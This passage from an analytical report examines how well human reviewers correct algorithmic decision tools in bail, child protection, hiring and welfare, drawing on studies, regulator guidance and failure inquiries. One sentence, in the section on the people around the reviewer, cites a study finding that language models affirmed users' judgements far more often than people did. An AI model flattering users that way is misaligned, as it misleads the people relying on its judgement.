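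If Albright is right, the argument that a reviewer provides accountability is weaker. Elish worried that operators take the blame for a machine's failures, but in Kentucky the recommendation may have let judges shift some of the blame for their own decisions. Albright's explanation would also mean that the benefits office could change Tomas's decisions just by rewording the screen. "Hold payment and investigate" might lead to more holds than a bare score of 60, although both convey the same estimate.

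### Sentencing and the wider court evidence

Overrides at sentencing are harder to assess because judges may lawfully consider more than risk. Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's work on risk scores at sentencing as part of the evidence that officials may respond to an algorithm differently depending on a person's age or social position. A judge may see youth as a reason for mercy, while a risk tool may add points for it. The Dane County tool, for example, adds two points for anyone aged 22 or under. A judge who overrides a 19-year-old's score may agree with the prediction but still think a long sentence would be wrong.

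Judges also seem to accept some errors more readily than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were too lenient and tended to discount those that were too harsh.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review is not exhaustive and deals mainly with the United States. Albright's large estimate does not necessarily contradict their conclusion, because it concerns the kind of bail judges set for people near one cut-off.

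The tools themselves could be much more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools, whose scores on a standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For a randomly chosen pair of people, one who got into trouble and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most judges in the court that Angelova and colleagues studied therefore did worse than a fairly weak tool.

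### How the Allegheny tool works

The most closely studied record of overrides comes from the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced its screening tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it. County staff decide whether to investigate most other reports, which mainly concern neglect.

The first version of the tool combined two models. One predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years of an investigation. The other predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The tool turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20, then showed only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If one child scored 15 for removal and 1 for a new report, and a sibling scored 3 and 10,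 the tool would show only the 15.

Before running the tool, a call worker looked into the report and recommended whether to investigate. Some participants in the heart-sound experiment likewise made a judgement before seeing a prediction. A supervisor then read the file and saw the score before making the final decision. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, but the supervisor could still cancel it.

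The county has changed the tool several times. Since late 2018 it has predicted only removal from home. For the highest-scoring reports, and for low-scoring reports without young children, staff now see a default decision instead of a number, and they can override it.

### When the screen showed the wrong scores

In the first version, some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count, such as the number of earlier reports about the family. The resulting errors were often small, but some scores were far too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that staff saw up to December 2017 with those they should have seen.

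Staff took the tool into account. Before its launch, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. After the launch, they investigated 71 per cent of those that qualified. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent, so staff were choosing different families rather than simply investigating more.

Staff did not automatically follow the wrong scores either. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Families that should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated as those that had it, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

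The investigators' later decisions support these choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with a mandatory label and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. The nine-point difference shows that they used other information, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. They would have investigated some of these families anyway, since many probably had true scores only slightly below 18.

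It probably helped that staff could still look up the family's real history and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might not do as well. The tool also gave no explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

This is some of the best evidence that reviewers in a real office can correct a model's errors. However, a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the tool would have calculated from the right data, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether reviewers can correct a working tool's misjudgments of families. Although staff corrected many individual scores, they apparently did not discover that the tool was faulty. A monitoring team that recalculated a sample of scores each week might have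 found the zeros quickly.

### Workers compared with the tool alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide. It assumes that the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, where the screen changed from "medium" to "high" risk, and uses corrected scores to avoid the fault. The table shows the share of children each method selected or would have selected. The two middle rows are partly calculated from the paper's totals.

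| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers dropped | −22% | −18% | |
| Workers added | +13% | +19% | |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Workers disagreed with the tool for more than a third of Black children and more than a third of white children. Overall, they selected fewer Black children and slightly more white children for investigation than the tool would have, which cut the gap between the two groups' investigation rates by more than half.

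Cheng and colleagues interviewed 13 workers and supervisors to find out why. Many thought the tool overestimated the risk for families who had a lot of contact with public agencies and underestimated it for families who paid for private care. In one case the researchers observed, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave it a score of 20. The worker saw no point in investigating a home where the child was not living. Since Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, corrections of this kind would narrow the racial gap. One supervisor described the narrower gap as an unintended outcome.

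The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children could also have narrowed without good judgement by the workers, because random reversals tend to narrow a gap by making both groups' results depend less on the tool. By a rough calculation from the published counts, workers reversed 31 per cent of the tool's decisions to investigate Black children and 35 per cent of its decisions to investigate white children. They reversed 45 per cent of its decisions not to investigate Black children and 40 per cent of those for white children. If they had reversed the same overall share of each kind of decision at random, the gap would have fallen to about five percentage points, which is smaller than the gap that remained after the workers' actual reversals.

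The workers' decisions were probably not close to random, given what happened with the wrong scores. But a narrower gap alone does not prove that the workers found the cases the tool had treated unfairly.

Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county later removed the child or somebody soon reported the child again, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone would have been right 51.0 per cent of the time and workers with the tool 46.5 per cent. The difference does not settle whether the workers were adding noise, although it is what one would expect if they were. The workers said they were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs, and did not consider removal within two years a good measure of whether a child was safe. The outcomes also depend on what the county did,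 since it is less likely to remove a child whose home nobody has visited.

### Workers before and after the tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical". The county designed the tool to assist staff and never let it make the decision. An agency that wanted to automate the decision might choose another cut-off or build a different model, so the 20-point gap describes a system that nobody has proposed.

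Cheng and colleagues can reasonably reply that critics fear agencies will one day automate such decisions to save money, so it is useful to know in advance what automation might do. The workers' gap was also smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 upwards, although the difference was among the largest at 15. Anyone who claims that human review corrects a model's bias also has to say what the model would have done without that review, even if that means inventing a policy.

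Rittenhouse and colleagues compared almost 80,000 reports about Black and white children from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and 6 points more likely when the two reports had the same score. Its introduction narrowed each gap by about 3 points.

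Attributing this to the tool assumes that nothing else that affected Black and white families differently changed at the same time. The two groups' investigation rates had followed similar trends before 2016, which gives the assumption some support. Rittenhouse and colleagues had a stronger check for removals from home, because abuse reports go to an investigator whatever the score. If some other reform had narrowed the racial gap in removals, it should have done so for abuse reports too. Relative to the gap for abuse reports, the gap in removals within three months for other reports narrowed by about 1.7 percentage points, which is roughly half its earlier size.

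The tool could make decisions more equal despite its 20-point gap because staff had been treating Black and white families with the same score differently, and the tool gave both the same number. Most of the change occurred among reports with high scores, where the screen made investigation the default. As in Kentucky, the recommendation may have mattered more than the prediction. In the Colorado trial in *Better Together?*, the largest racial change was among children with low scores, and the agency had no such default.

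A gap can also narrow because an agency intrudes on more white families. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, which opposes such tools, made this objection to the county's earlier claims of success and pointed out that the county had narrowed the gap in opened cases by opening more cases on white children (NCCPR, 2019).

The figures on investigations conflict. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, the investigation rate barely changed for white families and fell by about four percentage points for Black families. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, both rates rose, and the white rate rose more. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, while Cheng and colleagues counted children, and the two studies covered different years. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer missed removals and fewer unnecessary investigations in both groups. That would answer the objection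 if later removal is a good measure of danger.

Two of the three researchers helped create the tool. NCCPR (2022) names Putnam-Hornstein as a co-author of two of Allegheny's algorithms, and Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) cites Vaithianathan as lead author of a report on the tool's methods. Cheng and colleagues had no such role, but they too depended on the county for data and access to staff.

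### Recruiters who used or skipped a list

In the résumé experiments, Americans largely copied a biased tool's choices, while European professionals largely disregarded one. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, provide field data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, recruiters have started with a list of 100 candidates from a recommendation model. They can choose from the list and then search for more candidates, or skip it and do their own search.

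The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The table shows how likely women in the database were to be chosen, relative to men. A figure of 1 would mean an equal chance.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone, using only the top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter used the list, then searched | 0.85 |
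| – candidates taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates found in the later search | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list chose more women from it than they would have by following the model's ranking, and they found even more women when they searched. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together were fairer than either alone.

The advantage over the model is large, but the advantage over recruiters who skipped the list may not be real. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The model's lists were already more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them, at 0.71 compared with 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for the lists they skipped. A difference of about 0.03 therefore existed before recruiters chose anyone, compared with a final difference of only 0.04.

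It is also unclear how much of the imbalance is bias, because the figures compare the chosen candidates with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. When the vacancy is for an electrician, even a fair list will contain few women. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing contacted candidates with people in the same job category, and still found that recruiters favoured men in about 85 per cent of categories. They did not make that comparison for the model alone.

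The recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender, so they are unlikely to have balanced their lists deliberately. Kaya and Bogers suspect that closer reading helps, because the balance improved at each step from the CVs recruiters saw, to those they opened, to the people they contacted. Another possibility is that the model learned from a time when recruiters could see names and photographs, and that today's recruiters no longer act on them.

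Choosing more women did not seem to make the lists worse. Candidates on the more balanced lists were about as likely to respond positively, although Jobindex does not know who eventually got the job. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, was the only one of the two with access to the data.

Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers with high override rates made worse hires. This is compatible with the other hiring result, which concerns the balance between men and women rather than the quality of the people hired.

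### Why overrides widened some gaps and narrowed others

In Kentucky, human discretion had the opposite effect to that in Allegheny County. Cheng and colleagues cite a paper by Albright, which found that the racial gap in bail decisions was wider after the 2011 change than before it, and wider than the recommendations alone would have produced.

| Setting | Gap compared with the tool alone | Gap compared with people without the tool |
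|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Wider | Wider |
| Bail court with 62 judges | Narrower for about a third of judges | Not measured |
| Allegheny child protection | Narrower (9 points against 20) | Narrower, by 2 to 3 points |
| Danish recruitment | Narrower | Slightly narrower, but for different vacancies |

How well Allegheny's workers appear to do depends partly on the comparison. They look much better than the tool but only slightly better than their own past record. Defenders of human review will prefer the first comparison, and defenders of the tool will prefer the second. Neither shows how large the gap between groups of children should be, which depends on how often children in each group are really in danger.

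The direction of the overrides also matters. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Kentucky's judges more often rejected lenient recommendations when the defendant was Black. Allegheny's workers knew that their tool relied on contact with public agencies and did not properly consider the new allegation, which gave them reason to distrust many of the high scores that Black families received. Nothing comparable seems to have prompted Kentucky's judges to correct the tool in Black defendants' favour.

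Judges and child protection workers also face different risks when they override. A judge who sets money bail against a lenient recommendation is rarely held accountable for it, because a detained defendant has no chance to show that release would have been safe. A judge who is more suspicious of black defendants can therefore act on that suspicion at little personal risk. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores, and the racial gap narrowed most among reports with those scores.

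Overrides can widen the racial gap even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Kentucky's gap also widened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Suppose that in one county 900 white and 100 black defendants qualify for lenient bail, and the judge grants it to 80 per cent of each group. In another, 400 white and 600 black defendants qualify, and the judge grants it to 50 per cent of each. Across both counties, 71 per cent of the white defendants get lenient bail but only 54 per cent of the black ones. Someone checking either judge's decisions alone would find no difference by race. The state would have to combine the counties' records to see the gap, and then either persuade the second judge to follow the recommendations more often or find out whether that judge had good reasons not to.

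## How organisations set up human review

Most businesses that use AI report that somebody checks its output. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 700 of them between February and May 2025. According to *AI Adoption Research*, 67 per cent reported significant human input or checking, another 17 per cent reported some, and 2 per cent reported none.

Most of these 700 businesses probably weren't using AI to predict anything about people. While 85 per cent used it to process or write text, only 21 per cent used what the survey called machine learning. In interviews, checking often meant that the person who had asked ChatGPT for a blog post also proofread it. Only a few businesses had a set procedure, usually a checklist.

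The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a 2024 Bank of England survey which found that three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI. Of those uses, 55 per cent involved automated decisions, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The figures don't show whether a loan officer reads every application or only the few that the system can't settle. In hiring, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

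The ICO itself also spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought that their tools only supported decisions, because a manager made the final selection. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes from the evidence they provided that many are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but the finding casts doubt on a figure in the ICO's impact assessment, which reports that only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment attributes this partly to human involvement, but an employer who wrongly believes that a manager is deciding would also have answered no.

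Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017, which classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The EDPS reported in its 2025 advice that officers frequently followed the tool, and that its scores guided decisions on whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint.

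The EDPS calls this "a classic case of automation bias", but its evidence is weaker than that description suggests. It relies on observers' remarks in a 2019 news article, and cites neither an agreement rate nor a count of wrong predictions that officers accepted. The count matters because an officer who follows a correct prediction isn't making a mistake. The EDPS draws more convincing practical advice from such cases. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and plan its oversight accordingly.

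### Which cases a person sees

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take a recruiter 833 hours, or about 22 working weeks. Employers buy scoring tools largely to avoid this work, so requiring recruiters to review every application removes much of the reason to buy one. The ICO found that this conflict was greatest when employers rejected people.

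Some employers use a cut-off. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a system may reject them before a recruiter can look at their application. Other employers let a manager see every application but give the manager too little reason to open each one. In one ICO case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates.

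Like any reviewer who looks mainly at the cases a model picks out, this manager will rarely find a good candidate whom the tool scored too low. In the benefits office, by contrast, Tomas reviews the people the model suspects, so he can help Dana, whose file the hiring manager would probably never have opened.

An organisation could instead send people the cases the model is least equipped to handle. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. This works for problems the designers anticipated. The EDPS also warns that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle, so the most unusual claims might still not trigger an alert.

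Staff can also affect who gets a prediction. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States and observed that work in eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where pretrial officers question defendants in jail before calculating their risk scores. Some officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid having to arrange it. A judge may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

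### Who reviews and when they see the output

In Virginia, a pretrial officer who has met the defendant calculates the score and can recommend something different from the tool. A judge then makes the decision. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, which makes it easier to train and supervise the staff. Its pretrial officers can still influence judges through written reports on a defendant's finances, past conduct and drug use.

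A reviewer also needs to understand the subject and the tool. In the Basque Country, police have used a tool called EPV-R since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, and judges later began using it. According to the EDPS, both groups often lacked the training to interpret its output. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures and telling them which mistakes matter most. A bank might want its staff to look out for legitimate payments flagged as fraud, while a hospital might worry more about missed cancers.

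The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An office can easily test its procedures by asking what reviewers could consult besides the score. If there is nothing else, they have no information of their own to contribute.

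Organisations differ on when the reviewer should see the output. Some radiology departments encourage doctors to judge an image before they see the AI's recommendation, and Allegheny County's call workers made their own recommendation before running the tool. Hiring managers usually see the scores first, on a dashboard, and use them to choose whose answers to read. Judging first would mean reading every application, which they bought the tool to avoid.

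The ICO does not require reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's prediction. In its example of proper review, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can consult their CVs, and then decides. The EDPS recommends that auditors check which order works better in each setting. That seems wise, because experiments on judging first have had mixed results.

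### The screen and the clock

A hiring manager who sees a red label gets a conclusion before reading any of the candidate's answers. The EDPS warns that even the colours on a display can make people accept a result too quickly. Leaving information out can matter as much. Jobindex, for example, hides candidates' names and photographs from recruiters.

In Virginia, the report that goes to court generally contains the defendant's criminal history, the value of each risk factor and the tool's recommendation. Riley found that officers filled in the factors differently. One counted people as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, including informal work, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Officers also disagreed about what counted as a history of drug abuse, because the state's manual refers to treatment "in the past" without a time limit. Even a judge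 who knows the tool's formula can't tell from the report which definition the officer used. The office could reduce this opacity by printing the facts next to the score, such as "25 hours a week, cash in hand".

Few organisations in the published accounts give reviewers much time. The EDPS describes social media moderators who have seconds to judge each item that software flags. It also reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes suggested unsafe ones, and that many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The Los Angeles attorneys who review default judgments are similarly rushed.

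Neither the EDPS nor the ICO sets a minimum review time. A single figure would make little sense, because deciding whether a driver in a photograph is breaking the law takes longer than confirming that the photograph shows someone driving. The Dutch regulator says only that time limits and unclear interfaces can affect the outcome, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The benefits office could find its own minimum by timing how long Tomas needs to open and read the attachments in a typical claim, since a shorter target would not give him enough time to read them.

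### Reasons, permission and blame

Virginia's pretrial officers must justify each formal override to the court in a short paragraph. State guidelines also tell them not to override more than 15 per cent of the tool's recommendations. One officer who often used overrides told Riley that the state had questioned him about it and reviewed his compliance rate "from time to time", but had never punished him.

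Written reasons let a supervisor see whether an officer had information that the tool did not have. But officers who follow the tool's recommendation don't have to write anything, and the emissions experiment suggests that this kind of extra work discourages overrides. An office could avoid favouring agreement by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer followed the recommendation. *Automated decision making*, a summary of the ICO's draft guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that organisations should keep records of human involvement, and reasons from such a sample would be a good start to those records.

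From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

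Reviewers also fear blame. A Virginia officer told Riley about recommending against bail in rape cases where the tool recommends release, because "I don't want it to come back on me". The officer preferred to let the judge take responsibility for the release. The judge may then take the recommendation as a professional opinion about the defendant, when the officer meant it partly as self-protection. Each may expect the other to provide the real check.

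Another Virginia agency states in a disclaimer on every report that the tool generated the recommendation and that the recommendation does not reflect the opinion of anyone at the agency. Staff added the disclaimer after prosecutors blamed them for recommendations to release people, mostly in cases of domestic violence or child sexual abuse. It may protect the officers, but a judge who reads it also learns that nobody at the agency endorses the recommendation.

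Not every override was defensive. One officer described recommending jail for homeless heroin users with no family or friends, for fear that they would die if released. The tool doesn't account for that danger because it predicts missed court dates and arrests. Another officer believed that nobody should override the tool. Officers working from the same manual therefore disagreed about the purpose of their review, and a longer time limit or a better screen would not have resolved that disagreement.

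A reviewer may also share the organisation's interest in an unfair result, as the interviews with European HR and banking professionals suggested. The EDPS gives the example of a lender whose system and staff both favour excessive loan costs for customers. The reviewer in that case does not want to object, despite having the time, training and authority to do so.

When a review fails, the EDPS wants organisations to investigate the tools, alerts and procedures before blaming the reviewer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that legal responsibility should depend partly on how effective the set-up is. On that view, an adviser whose manager has banned overrides should bear much less responsibility than one who could have changed the result but didn't check it.

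### Reading an override rate

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The figure could mean that VioGén is very accurate or that officers hardly check it. The invented offices below all have the same agreement rate.

| Per 1,000 cases | Office A | Office B | Office C |
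|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mistakes left after review | 10 | 150 | 230 |

Office A has a good model and an excellent reviewer. Office B's reviewer is right every time they override, but misses three-quarters of the errors. Office C's reviewer does no better than someone choosing 50 cases at random, and leaves the office with more mistakes than the model made. A manager who saw only the row of overrides could not tell the three offices apart.

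Virginia's 15 per cent limit has the same weakness. If the tool were wrong in 20 per cent of cases, an officer who respected the limit would have to leave at least a quarter of its errors uncorrected. The limit would also fail to single out inaccurate officers if they override about as often as accurate ones, as was the case among the 62 bail judges.

Riley also found that officers could change a result without making a formal override. Some described aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court in writing, which doesn't count towards the limit on overrides. When a defendant was close to the cut-off, one officer would change the answers on employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers. The officer is then recorded as agreeing with the tool. In a county without a formal override policy, the head of pretrial services brought cake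 to the judges' meetings and had staff add a narrative to each case file.

Riley classifies these practices by asking whether an override follows a formal rule, whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer, who can observe it, and whether it breaks an enforceable rule. The changed answers do poorly on most of these criteria. An office could detect some of them by logging every edit to a form and looking for a cluster of scores just below the cut-off. That would mean closer surveillance of staff, which Riley considers a real drawback because officers' judgement can help in unusual cases.

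Override rates are still useful for deciding where to look. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had properly assessed its output. Routine agreement alone does not meet that description, which protects the reviewer in office A. Individual reviewers' rates are comparable only if the reviewers handle similar cases, which an office can arrange by distributing cases at random.

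Override rates for different groups can be more informative if the office also knows how often the model is wrong about each group. In the benefits office, the model holds 400 claims from people with irregular earnings and 100 from people with steady earnings, and 40 per cent of the held claims in each group are correct. Suppose that Tomas releases 80 of the 400 and 40 of the 100. He might have found every correct claim from the steady earners, but 160 of the irregular earners' claims are correct, so at least 80 of them must still be on hold. The office could not have established this from the override rates of 20 and 40 per cent alone, because the model might have been wrong less often about irregular earners.

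### Planted cases, second reviews and audits

Airports test security screeners' attention with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one, and their managers get a record of their performance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar checks for people who review automated decisions, because reviewers tend to become less vigilant when real errors are rare.

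If each invented office planted 40 wrong recommendations, the reviewer in office A would catch about 40, the one in B about 10 and the one in C about 2. The test can therefore distinguish between reviewers whose override rates were identical, but it is less precise when the differences are smaller. If a reviewer catches 10 of the 40, the true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 38 per cent. Comparing how well a reviewer protects two groups would take far more planted cases, since 20 per group could easily miss a gap of 20 percentage points.

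Planted cases are also harder to design for benefits claims than for luggage. An image of a gun in a suitcase calls for one right response, and stopping the image doesn't make anyone miss a flight. The benefits office could take old claims that staff had already checked, attach wrong recommendations, and make sure that no decision on them reached a claimant. If the errors were too obvious, the test would measure only whether Tomas was paying attention. The test would also need some planted cases with correct recommendations, to measure how often he changes them to wrong ones.

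A second review uses real cases. One person can check another's decision, or both can decide the same case without knowing the other's answer. The EDPS notes that deciding independently keeps the first decision from influencing the second. Independent review is clearly better for measuring Tomas's performance, and the second official should not see the model's score either.

Reviewing every case twice is expensive, so organisations often review a sample. The EDPS notes that this usually happens after the decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't protect people outside the sample. It suggests representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The extra checks can make the sample unrepresentative. If the office rechecks one in five childminders' claims but one in fifty of everyone else's, it must adjust for the difference when it calculates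 an overall error rate. Otherwise, each childminder's claim will carry ten times the weight of any other claim.

An outcome audit examines the results for everyone. The ICO expects employers to test their recruitment tools regularly and review them for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. But it found that only a few of the employers it spoke to regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias, and many had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair. The ICO's investigation did not examine outcomes, so it can't show how many applicants were disadvantaged.

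Monthly reviews suit a supermarket that hires all year better than a company that recruits graduates every autumn. They are most useful if the employer compares groups at each stage: the tool's ranking, the applications a manager opened and the people invited to interview. If a gap between groups already appears in the ranking, a better reviewer may not be the best remedy. If it appears only among the invitations, the manager may have caused it. Because rejected applicants never do the job, an audit can measure a gap more easily than it can identify whom the employer should have hired.

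Ugale (2026), who heads the Program Integrity Alliance, an American anti-fraud organisation, writes that government fraud examiners may rely too heavily on risk scores or look mainly for familiar kinds of fraud. Ugale therefore recommends that agencies use pilots and audits to examine how staff use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate.

Auditors also need to be checked. The EDPS describes Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into the institution. Organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests on human review. The EDPS cautions that this may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased, because a new auditor from the same organisation may not notice the bias.

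### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that most research focuses too narrowly on one person and one machine. A professional's judgement develops through contact with other people, so the quality of review depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect.

Banks worries that an official with a confident-looking score will stop asking colleagues for advice. Banks's evidence includes a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. That is a reason for concern about chatbots, but a benefits score involves no such flattery. The child protection teams in Colorado still discussed each report when they had a score, so organisations can use a tool without losing these discussions if they keep time for them.

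Banks draws on earlier calls for developers to study workplaces directly as well as consult experts. In Virginia, for example, a developer who read only the manual would assume that "employed" meant the same thing everywhere and that defendants without a score had refused an interview. Talking to two pretrial officers for an hour would have corrected the first assumption, and visiting the jail might have corrected the second.

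The article makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Closer relations are not always an improvement. The cake and the extra narratives helped a pretrial agency influence judges, but the person who told Riley about them said the narratives were not "based in science or best practices". Relations can also be hard to change. One pretrial manager asked the sheriff to make jail staff present the interviews fairly, but concluded that little could be done, partly because the sheriff's office was too far from the jail to supervise the staff.

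Affected people can report problems that neither staff nor developers would notice. The EDPS recommends clear appeals, feedback forms and anonymous ways to report suspected bias. Many people never complain, so complaints are a poor measure of how often a system fails, but they can help explain a failure. Dana could tell Tomas that the form has no field for an accountant's letter. He can release her payment that afternoon, but unless he has a way to tell the contractor, the model will keep flagging childminders who send one.

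## Inquiries and court cases where human review failed

When enough people complain, an ombudsman, an inspectorate or a court may investigate. Investigators can examine software, training material and case files, so they can often establish how human review broke down. But successful reviews rarely cause an inquiry, so inquiries don't show how often review fails. If review fails badly in 5 of 100 offices, the five resulting reports don't show whether the reviewers in the other 95 are excellent or just lucky.

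Human review can fail because nobody looks at the case, or because the reviewer lacks information, authority or time. Some of the systems in the table applied fixed rules rather than making predictions, but a person still checked, or was supposed to check, their output.

| Case | What the software did | What people could do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment benefits, 2013–2015 | Accused people of fraud, often by a fixed rule about wages | Nothing in about 22,000 cases; staff took some part in about 28,000 | A reviewer, or information |
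| Australian job seekers, 2022–2024 | Cancelled payments by fixed rules | Nothing | A reviewer |
| Uber drivers, 2023 ruling | Flagged suspected fraud | Staff reviewed the cases, but only symbolically | A real review |
| Dutch probation, from 2018 | Predicted reoffending with a learned model | Disagree, if they gave reasons | Information |
| Australian aged care, from November 2025 | Set funding and priority by fixed rules | Enter the answers | Authority |

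### Cases that nobody reviewed

Michigan's MIDAS system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported her actual weekly earnings, and MIDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. A reviewer could probably have settled this with one telephone call. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

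The 93 per cent error rate for these automatic accusations comes from the agency's recheck of 22,427 of them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports a $20 million settlement and says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. That number of people looks too high. According to the agency, 40,000 people were involved in all the cases it was rechecking, including those with some staff involvement, and it upheld many of those. Its error rates imply roughly 34,000 unsupported accusations, some of them against the same person.

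Australia's welfare system automatically cancelled job seekers' payments without the human review that the law required. Since 2022, an official has had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment, even if the person had no reasonable excuse for missing an appointment or failing to apply for jobs. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the departments never built this step into the process, so the system kept cancelling payments whenever nobody had recorded an excuse. The cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

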